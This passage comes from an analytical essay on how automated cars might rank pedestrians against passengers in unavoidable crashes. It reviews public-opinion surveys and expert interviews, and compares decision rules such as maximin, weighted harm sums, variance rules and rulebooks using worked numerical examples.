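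Because the site varied these features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each separately. Each estimate is the rate at which players spared groups with a feature minus the rate at which they spared groups without it. The estimate for being younger is 0.49. A younger group always faced an older one in these scenarios, so players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The estimate for staying on course over swerving is only 0.06, so players chose to stay on course 53% of the time and to swerve 47%.

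Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and French territories.

| Preference | Strength worldwide | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
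| More lives over fewer | Strong | Stronger in individualistic cultures |
| Young over old | Strong | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal over illegal crossers | Moderate | Similar in all clusters, but weaker in poorer countries |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Similar in all clusters |

The preference for pedestrians over passengers is the second weakest of the nine, ahead only of the preference for staying on course. Awad and colleagues consider both too weak to be "fully relevant for policy debates".

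The Moral Machine helps to show whether the public favours pedestrians only because cars injure them more badly, since everyone in the losing group dies, whether on foot or in the car. Players still favoured pedestrians, but only slightly, so a designer who wants to give pedestrians a large valence will have to find support elsewhere.

The data also contradict part of Evans and colleagues' six-class ranking, which puts people over 65 above other adults. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters with an ordinary adult, only criminals, cats and dogs did worse than elderly women, and elderly men did little better. The case for ranking older people highly therefore has to rest on something like frailty, which already counts toward older people's claims.

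The players chose to take part. About 70% of them were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, most of the estimates changed little. The estimate for pedestrians, which matters most for a "pedestrians first" ranking, did change, so it depends the most on who played.

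### When people can choose equality

Moral Machine players had to choose a group to kill on every screen, so they could not directly say that a feature should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. In April 2019, they surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked about one feature at a time, for example whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. About half the participants had to pick one of these two answers, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

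When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents saved women over men, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was an option. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally, and equal treatment was also the most common answer for pedestrians and passengers. The only exception was the question about numbers, where most respondents still wanted to save the larger group.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, objected to the wording of the answers. The first two contained the word "kill", but the third referred only to treating lives equally. An equally accurate version, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", would have sounded much worse.

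Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In July 2019, they asked 843 Americans the questions again, but changed the third answer so that the car would decide "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender, but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. The wording affected the answers, but it does not explain all of the preference for equality.

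In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only "structural" features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also considered personal features such as age and gender. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. Both cars used structural features, which Bigman and Gray define to include being a pedestrian or a passenger, and participants could not choose a car that ignored them. The result therefore doesn't show that people support ranking by road-user type. Bigman and Gray criticise the Moral Machine for the same weakness.

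The Moral Machine team had its own unpublished data on equality. After playing, users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not count. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for pedestrians against passengers. The sliders started at a rough estimate of each user's preferences, which may have influenced the final settings, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved that particular slider. The midpoint was not the most common setting for age, numbers or legal crossing.

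The two teams therefore disagree mainly about age, which European law does not allow as a basis for weighing lives anyway. Their results agree on pedestrians and passengers. People lean slightly towards the pedestrian when they have to favour one, but most often choose to treat both equally when that is an option.

### Imagining oneself in the car

People may also answer differently if they picture themselves as the passenger. In six online studies published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan gave participants short written stories in which a car must either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passengers. In the first study, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the paper. Participants approved of cars that would make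 this sacrifice and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

According to Krügel's 2024 Munich dissertation, participants still thought the sacrifice more moral when they or a family member were in the car, although by a much smaller margin. Their moral judgement therefore differed from their choice as customers. A designer who bases valences on moral judgements will rank occupants lower than one who bases them on buying intentions, though both could claim to follow public opinion.

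These studies show little about priority for pedestrians as such, because the pedestrians who gained the most approval also outnumbered the passengers, so someone who cared only about numbers would give the same answers. A 2023 study of 460 participants by Sui varied which side had more people. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were reluctant to sacrifice themselves to save five others, but also reluctant to sacrifice five people to save one pedestrian. The second result counts against giving pedestrians strict priority.

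### Choosing between small risks

All of these studies treat death as certain. In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl gave 1,807 people in Germany a choice closer to ordinary driving. Each participant saw an automated car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one side made a collision there more likely, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

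Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about 2.2 steps for each additional passenger, even though staying in the middle would have best avoided a collision. When participants imagined riding in the automated car themselves, the figure was 1.6 steps, but the two figures did not differ significantly. They accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In a follow-up study, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle was the safest place for them, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result.

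This seems to conflict with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding, but the sacrifice in their study was certain death, whereas here it was a tiny increase in an already small risk. Even with five people on one side and one on the other, participants moved the car only about 8 to 11 steps from the middle on average, where the extra danger was still slight. Krügel and Uhl concede that participants may not have truly identified with the passenger, and suggest repeating the study with money at stake.

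Some participants saw a cyclist on one side instead of a car. When the car on the other side had one person in it, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). As the number of people in the other car rose, participants moved the automated car closer to the cyclist, much as they did with a one-passenger car in the cyclist's place, so they did not put the cyclist's safety before everyone else's.

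Every collision was fatal, so greater vulnerability could not explain any bonus for the cyclist. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify such a bonus. This matches Kauppinen's argument about who brings the danger, but the survey provides only weak evidence that the public agrees with it.

Krügel and Uhl repeated this kind of experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries and reported "strikingly similar" preferences across cultures (*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, 2025). In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This result is more encouraging for a common international rule than the Moral Machine's, in which clusters of countries differed most over personal features such as age and social status.

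### What experts think

The people who design these cars may not share the public's views. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on automated vehicles and three of whom worked for regulators. In one of their two scenarios, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds.

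Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake. Ten thought that obeying traffic rules mattered most, and ten appealed to responsibility or risk. Five said that people's character mattered, and three insisted on protecting the occupant whatever else changed. One of those three reported hearing from several companies that the survival of people inside the vehicle came first.

Eight of those who appealed to responsibility refused to let the car hit the pedestrian on the pavement, however many occupants would die. They argued that the occupants, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. One extended this to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the risk for them. This view is much harsher than Kauppinen's argument about liability supports.

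The counts do not show how common each view is among experts. Milford and colleagues selected suitable experts and found more through referrals instead of drawing a random sample. Almost all of the participants worked in Western countries, and the follow-up questions varied between participants. The interviews are more useful for showing why people favour one side, which a survey that recorded only their choices could not do. For example, some experts wanted the car to avoid groups because a group's movements are harder to predict, not because more lives have more value.

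Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about an automated car that is taking its passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic code. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may depart from the code when strict obedience would undermine important values and doing so is properly justified.

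This differs from the view of some of Milford and colleagues' experts, who insisted on rules. The difference makes sense because crossing an empty lane endangers nobody, while mounting the pavement may kill someone. The cyclist case also doesn't require ranking people. Comparing their claims is enough, because the cyclist's interest in safety is more important than the passenger's interest in arriving on time.

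### Turning answers into ranks and weights

The easiest way to turn a survey into a ranking is to follow the majority, but this treats a majority of 53% the same as one of 95%. If most people would spare a pedestrian over a passenger when both face death, pedestrians rank first. The ranking also ignores how much people care about each feature compared with the others. Moral Machine players had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians and a strong one for saving more lives. Giving pedestrians strict priority would let the weak preference override the strong one, which is the opposite of what the players wanted.

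A designer might try to preserve the size of a preference by turning it into a weight. In the Moral Machine, for example, players spared the younger group 74.5% of the time. The designer could divide 74.5 by 25.5 and give young people a weight of 2.9. The car would then treat a 10% risk to a young person as equal to a 29% risk to an old one.

The percentage measures how many choices favored the young, not how much extra risk players would impose on an old person to protect a young one. Every player who spared the young might have used age only to break a tie, and might have switched sides if the older person had faced a slightly higher risk, so a large majority is compatible with a weight very close to 1.

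The estimates also depend on how the researchers paired the groups. The Moral Machine's main results come from scenarios that always set young against old, or male against female. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal space to scenarios with similar groups on both sides would halve the estimates for age and four other character features, and increase the estimate for pedestrians. A designer who used the estimates as weights would therefore program the car differently depending on the mix of scenarios, even if the public's views were the same.

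A better method is to find the point at which people switch. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an experiment that did this. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, from 10% to 90%, participants set the level of risk to the pedestrians above which the car should hit a wall instead. If there were one person on each side, the weight would follow directly:

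pedestrian's weight = driver's risk ÷ pedestrian's risk at the switching point

Someone who accepted a 50% risk to the driver once the pedestrian's risk passed 40% would give the pedestrian a weight of 1.25 (50 divided by 40). With five pedestrians, someone who counted everyone equally would accept the same risk to the driver once each pedestrian's risk passed 10%. The formula would then give a weight of 5 to a person with no preference for pedestrians. Designers would have to separate the effect of the number of pedestrians from any preference for them before using the result.

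Even a well-designed version may not produce a single weight. The same person might switch at 40% when the driver's risk is 50%, but at 90% when the driver's risk is 90%, which gives weights of 1.25 and 1. Participants could also tell the car to always hit the wall or always drive towards the pedestrians. These answers imply an infinite weight and a weight of zero, so the group has no meaningful average. A designer could use the median, but would then overrule everyone who thought the car should never make the trade.

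The result of the calculation also depends on whose answers go into it. Krügel and Uhl's sample covered ages 18 to 69, and 93% of participants had a driving licence. That is reasonable for a survey of German adults, but it leaves out children and people aged 70 and over, and includes few people who cannot drive. These groups are the most likely to depend on walking, and a ranking affects how much danger they face.

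### Whether a valence is a popularity score

In the dissertation, Krügel reviews objections to this research that go beyond its methods. Critics argue that ethics requires reasons for and against the preferences that surveys collect, and that some of those preferences are racist or otherwise indefensible. They add that most respondents have had little experience of automated cars and may change their minds once they have more. Awad and colleagues accept that views could shift when real people die, and suggest that the conflicting results may reflect preferences that have not yet settled.

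Prejudice is the most serious of these problems for a theory that takes its valences from public opinion. Moral Machine players tended to spare executives over homeless people, but when they used the sliders, they most often chose to treat people of high and low status equally. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not show that people wanted self-driving cars to act on it.

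Evans and colleagues can reply that a valence does not measure popularity, so a designer need not copy every bias found in surveys. This is a good answer to the problem of prejudice. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo and Möck (2024) similarly defend a role for evidence about public morality in regulation, while distinguishing its use from its abuse.

But the reply weakens the reason for separating claims from valences, which are supposed to represent public acceptance. If designers may reject public preferences they consider unfair, the valences include the designers' own moral judgement. Designers could keep the survey results they like, discard the others and still describe the ranking as socially acceptable. To prevent this, they would have to publish their grounds for excluding a preference before they saw the results.

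What people prefer can also differ from what they will accept. Someone who would choose to save a pedestrian may still be willing to share the road with a car that treats pedestrians and passengers equally. Most of these studies measure only which outcome people prefer. Bigman and Gray's question about which car to allow on the road comes closer to what the theory needs, but a survey of acceptance would have to describe each policy separately and let people reject all of them. The policies should include giving everyone equal weight, favouring pedestrians only when the risks are nearly equal, and protecting a pedestrian at any cost to the car's passengers.

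## Turning the ranking into a decision rule

Two cars can both rank pedestrians first and still need different decision rules. One might favour pedestrians only when the risks are nearly equal, while the other gives them strict priority, protecting them whatever the risk to others. A designer has to choose a rule; Evans and colleagues have proposed several, and other engineers have worked out how to program strict priority.

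### Risk-averse altruism and threshold egoism

In 2020, Evans and colleagues published pseudocode for the moral profile they call risk-averse altruism. The software first calculates the harm to every road user in every collision that might follow from its next action. It then takes these steps:

1. Keep the manoeuvres whose collisions fall below the danger threshold for their type.
2. If there are none, choose the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm to the car's occupants.
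3. Otherwise, choose from the manoeuvres it kept the one with the lowest expected harm to the highest-ranked road user.
4. If several manoeuvres tie, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the occupants.

The profile is based on the idea that passengers may accept some injury for someone else's sake, but not death or serious disability. Evans and colleagues think such a profile could calm public fears of "killer cars".

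Threshold egoism reverses the roles. There is no separate pseudocode for it, but the paper's description and example imply these steps:

1. Keep the manoeuvres that put nobody who ranks above the occupants at severe risk.
2. If there are any, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the occupants.
3. Otherwise, choose the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm to the people who rank above the occupants.

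Step 3 is incomplete because protecting two people who rank above the occupants may require different manoeuvres. In the paper's example, one manoeuvre is best for both people. When that isn't the case, the designer would have to use the ranking again to decide which person to protect.

Each of the two moral profiles softens a simpler rule by adding a limit to it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) describes a "heroic self-sacrifice" algorithm, under which the car always sacrifices itself and its passenger, and a "Randian" one, under which the driver's interests always come first.

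Risk-averse altruism uses very little of the ranking. Suppose that, in the street example, the pedestrian would be equally safe whether the automated car hit the wall or the oncoming car. The people in the oncoming car outrank the automated car's occupants, but the tie-break protects the occupants. A designer could avoid this by breaking ties in favour of the next road user down the ranking.

The pseudocode also differs from the paper's explanation of it. The pseudocode compares the danger threshold with the change in the car's own velocity, while the text and the worked example use the difference between the two parties' velocities before impact. The model assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not slow the car, so a collision with a pedestrian always passes the pseudocode's test but fails the other test at high speed. In one of the paper's examples, the two tests lead to different collisions.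 The pseudocode's test fits the profile's purpose better because it measures the danger to the passengers, but a programmer who followed it would not reproduce the published result.

### Rawls and the worst-off person

The profiles protect people according to their rank or their place in the car. A rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls instead protects whoever would be worst off. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He called this imaginary situation the original position. He thought people in it would guard against ending up in the worst position, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

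Leben applied this idea to crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The software would work as follows:

1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest of these probabilities for each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre for which this lowest probability is highest.
4. If there is a tie, compare the second-lowest probabilities, and so on.

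Steps 2 and 3 are the maximin rule, short for maximising the minimum. Adding step 4 gives the rule that economists and philosophers call leximin. Leben's algorithm needs no valences or danger threshold, and it does not distinguish between pedestrians and passengers.

It also largely ignores what happens to everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 50% chance of survival and four others a 99% chance, while another gives all five a 51% chance. The software would choose the second manoeuvre because its lowest survival probability is one percentage point higher, even though it has 2.45 expected deaths and the first has 0.54.

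Gogoll and Müller's argument for minimising total harm also has people choose without knowing their position, but those people want the best average chance of survival, while Leben's care only about the worst position. In this example, the average chance is 89% under the first manoeuvre and 51% under the second. Someone would have to be extraordinarily cautious to give up 38 percentage points of average chance to raise the worst chance by one point, so self-interest behind a veil of ignorance is a weak argument for maximin here.

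In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling objects, among other things, that Leben's algorithm takes maximin out of the setting Rawls intended it for. Feldhaus largely agrees in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2026). Rawls described four stages in which people choose principles of justice, then a constitution, then laws, and finally apply those laws to particular cases. The veil of ignorance lifts gradually and is gone by the last stage, where Keeling and Feldhaus place crash decisions.

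This objection is weaker than it looks, because the software deals with a particular crash but its designer writes a general rule for future crashes involving people nobody can yet identify. Designing the software is therefore more like making a law than applying one. But lawmakers are not in the original position, so Leben still needs a separate argument for maximin.

Keeling also objects that maximin gives the worst-off person's claim too much weight. According to Feldhaus, Leben's algorithm would save one passenger's life no matter how many pedestrians this left with lifelong disabilities. Leben replies that such cases are very unlikely, and that he would always rather be a disabled pedestrian than a dead passenger. Feldhaus points out that not everyone shares this preference, since some people who suffer severely choose to end their lives. Even if everyone did prefer disability to death,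 they could still think that preventing fifty lifelong disabilities matters more than preventing one death.

### The contractarian rule

The 2023 chapter describes Evans and colleagues' own Rawlsian rule only in words. Set out as steps, it runs:

1. Discard manoeuvres that break the traffic code.
2. Discard manoeuvres that endanger people who had no part in the situation.
3. From the rest, choose the manoeuvre that makes the largest expected harm as small as possible, provided that everyone else's expected harm stays below the danger threshold.
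4. If this is impossible, let valence decide.

Besides the harm estimates, the software needs a usable version of the traffic code and a way to tell who is involved. The first two steps may leave it with little choice. If the street in the opening example had a solid centre line and a pavement in front of the wall, those steps would rule out both swerves. The car would then hit the pedestrian without using the ranking, which puts pedestrians first.

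Steps 3 and 4 also overlap when hitting the wall would leave only the occupants above the danger threshold and going straight on would leave only the pedestrian above it. Both manoeuvres meet the condition in step 3, because each leaves everyone else below the threshold, so the software could choose the smaller harm. But step 4 also applies, because the car cannot bring everyone below the threshold. If the pedestrian ranks first but the occupants face the larger harm, step 3 protects the occupants and step 4 protects the pedestrian, so the programmer has to decide which step applies.

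Valence may also come in earlier, because the chapter adds in a parenthesis that the software should take valence weights into account when it finds the largest expected harm. If a pedestrian with a weight of 2 faces an expected harm of 6, and a passenger with a weight of 1 faces 10, the software would treat the pedestrian as worse off, because 2 × 6 is 12, which is more than 10. Rawls's reasoning does not support this weighting, since it gives priority to whoever is actually worst off.

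The research team had tried a different version in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020), by de Moura, Chatila and colleagues. In that version, the software first finds the manoeuvre that spreads expected harm most evenly, as measured by standard deviation. It then reduces the largest expected harm as far as possible without making anyone else worse off than under that manoeuvre. The 2023 rule lets the car make other people worse off, as long as they stay below the danger threshold. This gives the software more freedom to help the person in most danger, but it also makes the result depend on a threshold that researchers can estimate only roughly.

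### Adding up weighted harms

A designer who thinks that everyone's harm should count, and not only the worst-off person's, can add the harms together. The simplest rule chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest value of:

total = sum, over all road users, of (valence weight × expected harm)

If every weight is 1, this is the utilitarian rule of minimising total harm. If pedestrians have a weight of 2 and passengers a weight of 1, the car will accept up to two units of expected harm to a passenger to spare a pedestrian one unit. The software needs no danger threshold and can compare any number of manoeuvres.

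The rule ignores how harm is distributed. Evans and colleagues call this a flagrant problem with utilitarianism, because in some cases the car would almost seem to be "targeting a specific road user to save all others". A designer who chooses this rule keeps the valences but gives up the theory's contractualist restriction on adding claims together.

De Moura and colleagues also gave each vehicle a single harm score, however many people were in it, so a full minibus would count for no more than a car with only a driver. A utilitarian would count every person when minimising harm. To do that, the software would have to estimate the number of occupants and add up their individual harms.

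### The variance rule

Evans and colleagues offer another rule for designers who want low total harm but also care about its distribution. The software multiplies each road user's expected harm by a measure of inequality before adding:

total = sum, over all road users, of (valence weight × variance × expected harm)

Variance normally measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its average. The 2023 chapter does not make clear whether the software should compare a person's harm with other people's or with the same person's harm under other manoeuvres. The results that de Moura and colleagues published in 2020, before they added valence weights, match a comparison with other people's harm. For each road user, the software takes the difference between their expected harm and the average for everyone, squares it, and multiplies the result by their expected harm.

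De Moura and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with two pedestrians in the road and an oncoming car. These are their figures for two of the manoeuvres, which use the same steering:

| Manoeuvre | Occupants | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

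The software accelerates because this gives the lower total, even though it makes all four parties worse off and endangers a second pedestrian. If the car holds its speed, the average harm is 1.45, and the first pedestrian's harm is 3.24 above it, which accounts for about 49 of the 50 points. Endangering the second pedestrian raises the average to 2.69, so the first pedestrian's harm is not as far above it and contributes only about 24 points.

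The rule therefore doesn't reduce total harm and inequality together, which was its designers' aim. Philosophers call this kind of problem levelling down, where the result is more equal only because some people have lost and nobody has gained. In the extreme case, a manoeuvre that killed everyone would have a total of zero if their expected harms were equal. Valence weights would make no difference, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

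De Moura and colleagues noticed that the rule had worse consequences than their other two in this example, and suggested that a measure other than variance might work better. The 2023 chapter keeps the variance but mentions using the unsquared difference from the average instead. With the figures above, this gives totals of about 16 for holding speed and 22 for accelerating, so the car would make the better choice. Equal harms would still total zero, however severe they were.

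A safer method is to square each person's expected harm and add up the squares. One harm of 10 then counts as much as four harms of 5, so the car avoids concentrating harm on one person. Making someone worse off, however, always raises the total. In the simulation, the total would be about 23 for holding speed and about 46 for accelerating. A designer who wants to keep the variance rule could instead have the software discard any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than some other manoeuvre.

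### Strict priority and rulebooks

Under strict priority, the software minimises expected harm to the highest-ranked class and uses expected harm to the next class only to break ties. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a general way to program such priorities. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a score for how badly a possible outcome violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A speeding rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a harm rule might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to people's bodies.

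A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by importance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, there is a more important rule that it violates less badly. When the rules form a single list, the software compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only when they tie. To program a "pedestrians first" ranking, the designer would put the rule against harming pedestrians at the top and the rule against harming passengers below it.

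Rulebooks suit situations where harm is unavoidable because they still work when every manoeuvre violates the top rule. The software chooses the manoeuvre that violates it least. The choice then depends on which rules the designer puts at the top. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were a pedestrian who had stepped out without looking, the same order could put avoiding blame above avoiding a death.

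The designer of a rulebook can give two rules equal importance or leave their order open. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference the rulebook already contains: settling an open order, merging equally important rules into one score, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook that put human safety above property, and manufacturers could fill in the details without contradicting it. But manufacturers would decide any order the regulator left open, including the order of pedestrians and passengers.

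### Adding probability to a rulebook

The original rulebooks compare complete outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts them to this problem. For each manoeuvre, the software works out the range of possible violations of a rule and their probabilities. A risk measure turns this range into one number, and the designer sets a tolerance for each rule:

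score = risk − tolerance, or zero if the risk is within the tolerance

The software then uses these scores in the rulebook as before. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards some pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance that one of them will step into the road, and it increases if the car slows down, because some pedestrians will think the car is giving way. The top rule scores a collision by the square of the impact speed:

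| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Impact speed | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe, so it is worse than keeping going if risk is measured by the average, but better if risk is measured by the worst case. The rulebook ranks keeping to the lane below avoiding collisions, and traffic flow and passenger comfort lower still. Hard braking does badly on flow and comfort, and moving over breaks the lane rule.

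Wongpiromsarn shows that each of the four manoeuvres can come out best:

- **Keep going** is best if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, because this manoeuvre violates none of the lower rules.
- **Brake hard** is best if the designer does not accept even that chance and requires the car to stay centred in its lane.
- **Move over** is best if the designer does not accept that chance but allows the car to drift by a metre.
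- **Slow gently** can be best if the designer looks at the worst case and tolerates a score of 175 but not 225.

The order of the rules is the same in all four cases. Two manufacturers could therefore both truthfully claim that avoiding pedestrians was their top priority, even if one's car drove past at full speed and the other's stopped. A regulator who wanted to control how cars treat pedestrians would have to specify the risk measure and the tolerance as well as the ranking. Evans and colleagues' rules use the average, one of the options.

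### Ranks compared with weights

The main weakness of strict priority is that a tiny gain for the highest class can outweigh a huge loss for the next one. Suppose a car has two options:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 41% | 5% |
| Swerve into the wall | 40% | 60% |

Under strict priority, the car swerves because this lowers the pedestrian's risk by one percentage point, even though it raises the passenger's by 55. If the pedestrian has a weight of 2 and the passenger a weight of 1, the weighted risks total 87 for braking and 140 for swerving, so the car brakes. It would swerve only if the pedestrian's weight were above 55, and few people who want pedestrians to come first would defend a weight that high. The car is also unlikely to estimate these risks to within one point, so under strict priority the passenger could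 die because of a measurement error.

Wongpiromsarn's tolerances are partly meant to solve this problem. If two manoeuvres both keep the pedestrian's risk within the tolerance, the software treats them as equally good for the pedestrian and compares the passenger's risk. But in some of the most dangerous situations, where the ranking matters most, every manoeuvre leaves the pedestrian's risk above the tolerance, and tiny differences decide the outcome again.

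It might seem easier to have the software ignore small differences at any level of risk, but this can make its preferences go round in a circle. Suppose it ignores differences of up to one percentage point in the pedestrian's risk:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% |
| B | 21% | 20% |
| C | 22% | 10% |

B beats A, because the pedestrian's risks count as equal and the passenger is safer. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the pedestrian's risk is two points lower. Each manoeuvre loses to another, so none is best. Wongpiromsarn's method avoids such circles because the software gives each manoeuvre a fixed score on each rule before comparing manoeuvres. Sorting the risks into fixed bands, such as 20% to 25%, would also avoid circles, but it would bring back the sudden reversals that a danger threshold causes.

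One important practical advantage of strict priority is that the software never has to put pedestrians' and passengers' injuries on a common scale, which Evans and colleagues' harm formula fails to do reliably. The software only has to compare one pedestrian's injuries with another's, or with the same pedestrian's under a different manoeuvre. If the rule used weights instead, every error in the common scale would affect the result. A strict ranking is also easier for the public to understand, and no number of lower-ranked claims can outweigh a higher one.

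These advantages are most convincing when the ranks separate very different things. Hardly anyone would object to a car that accepted a lot of property damage to slightly reduce someone's risk of death. It is much harder to justify accepting a large increase in one person's risk to slightly reduce another's. A rulebook lets a designer treat the two cases differently, for example by putting harm to people at the top, with pedestrians' and passengers' harms merged into one weighted score, and property and traffic flow below it. Some planners already combine several principles. The one described in IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* aims both to minimise risk and to give priority to those who might be worst affected.

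### Choosing the weights

A designer who uses weights has to find numbers for them. Evans and colleagues suggest drawing up standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and then looking for the range of weights that gives the best results. For one pedestrian and one passenger, the designer can fix the passenger's weight at 1, and each case then sets a limit on the pedestrian's weight.

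Suppose the car must either go straight on and endanger only the pedestrian, or hit a wall and endanger only the passenger. A panel considers two cases:

- The pedestrian's risk of death is 50% and the passenger's is 60%. The panel wants the car to protect the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's weight must be more than 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.
- The pedestrian's risk is 20% and the passenger's is 60%. The panel wants the car to protect the passenger, so the pedestrian's weight must be less than 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

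Any weight between 1.2 and 3 fits both answers, but the choice within this range can still change whom the car protects. If the pedestrian's risk is 30% and the passenger's is 60%, a car with a weight of 1.5 protects the passenger and a car with a weight of 2.5 protects the pedestrian. The manufacturers of both cars could show that they passed every standard case. To narrow the range, the panel would have to add cases in which the remaining weights lead to different decisions.

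More cases may also show that no single weight works. Suppose the panel wants the car to protect the passenger when the pedestrian's risk is 10% and the passenger's is 11%. The pedestrian's weight would then have to be less than 1.1, which contradicts the first case. The panel may have made a mistake, or it may think that pedestrians deserve extra protection only when their risk is high. Evans and colleagues allow the weight in their formula for ordinary driving to be a function instead of a constant, and a designer could do the same here. But a flexible enough function can fit almost any set of answers, including inconsistent ones. The designer should therefore set some cases aside when fitting the function, then check whether the finished rule gives acceptable answers to them.

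The weights also depend on how the software measures harm. If it overestimates passengers' injuries, the fitting process will give pedestrians a higher weight to compensate. If engineers then correct the injury estimates but keep the old weight, it will favour pedestrians more than the panel intended. The engineers would therefore have to refit the weights whenever they changed the harm model. A regulator who fixed the weights in law but not the harm model would not know how much priority pedestrians were getting.

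## One collision worked through under each rule

The 2020 paper describes its street example in enough detail to work out where each decision rule would steer the car. Evans and colleagues model the automated car as a BMW X5 weighing 2,105 kg and the oncoming car as a Citroën C-Zero weighing 1,065 kg, both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The young pedestrian, here a child, is crossing the road 7 metres ahead of the BMW's rear axle, and so only a few metres from its front bumper. They give the child a mass of 80 kg, which is more typical of an adult, but the model does not use a pedestrian's mass.

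If a manoeuvre works as planned, hitting the oncoming car causes a harm of 8.77 to the BMW's occupants and 16.80 to the people in the lighter Citroën. Hitting the child causes a harm of 15.71 to the child and none to the BMW's occupants, and hitting the wall causes a harm of 15.80 to the BMW's occupants.

Manoeuvres don't always work as planned. If the software steers straight on, the car has an 80% chance of hitting the child, a 10% chance of hitting the Citroën and a 10% chance of hitting the wall. The occupants' expected harm from going straight on is therefore 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or 2.46. A swerve to either side has a 10% chance of falling short and hitting the child, so both swerves leave the child with an expected harm of 0.1 × 15.71, or 1.57. These are the published expected harms, with the total and the largest harm added for each manoeuvre:

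| Manoeuvre | Occupants | Oncoming car | Pedestrian | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 | 23.71 | 15.12 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 | 16.71 | 12.57 |
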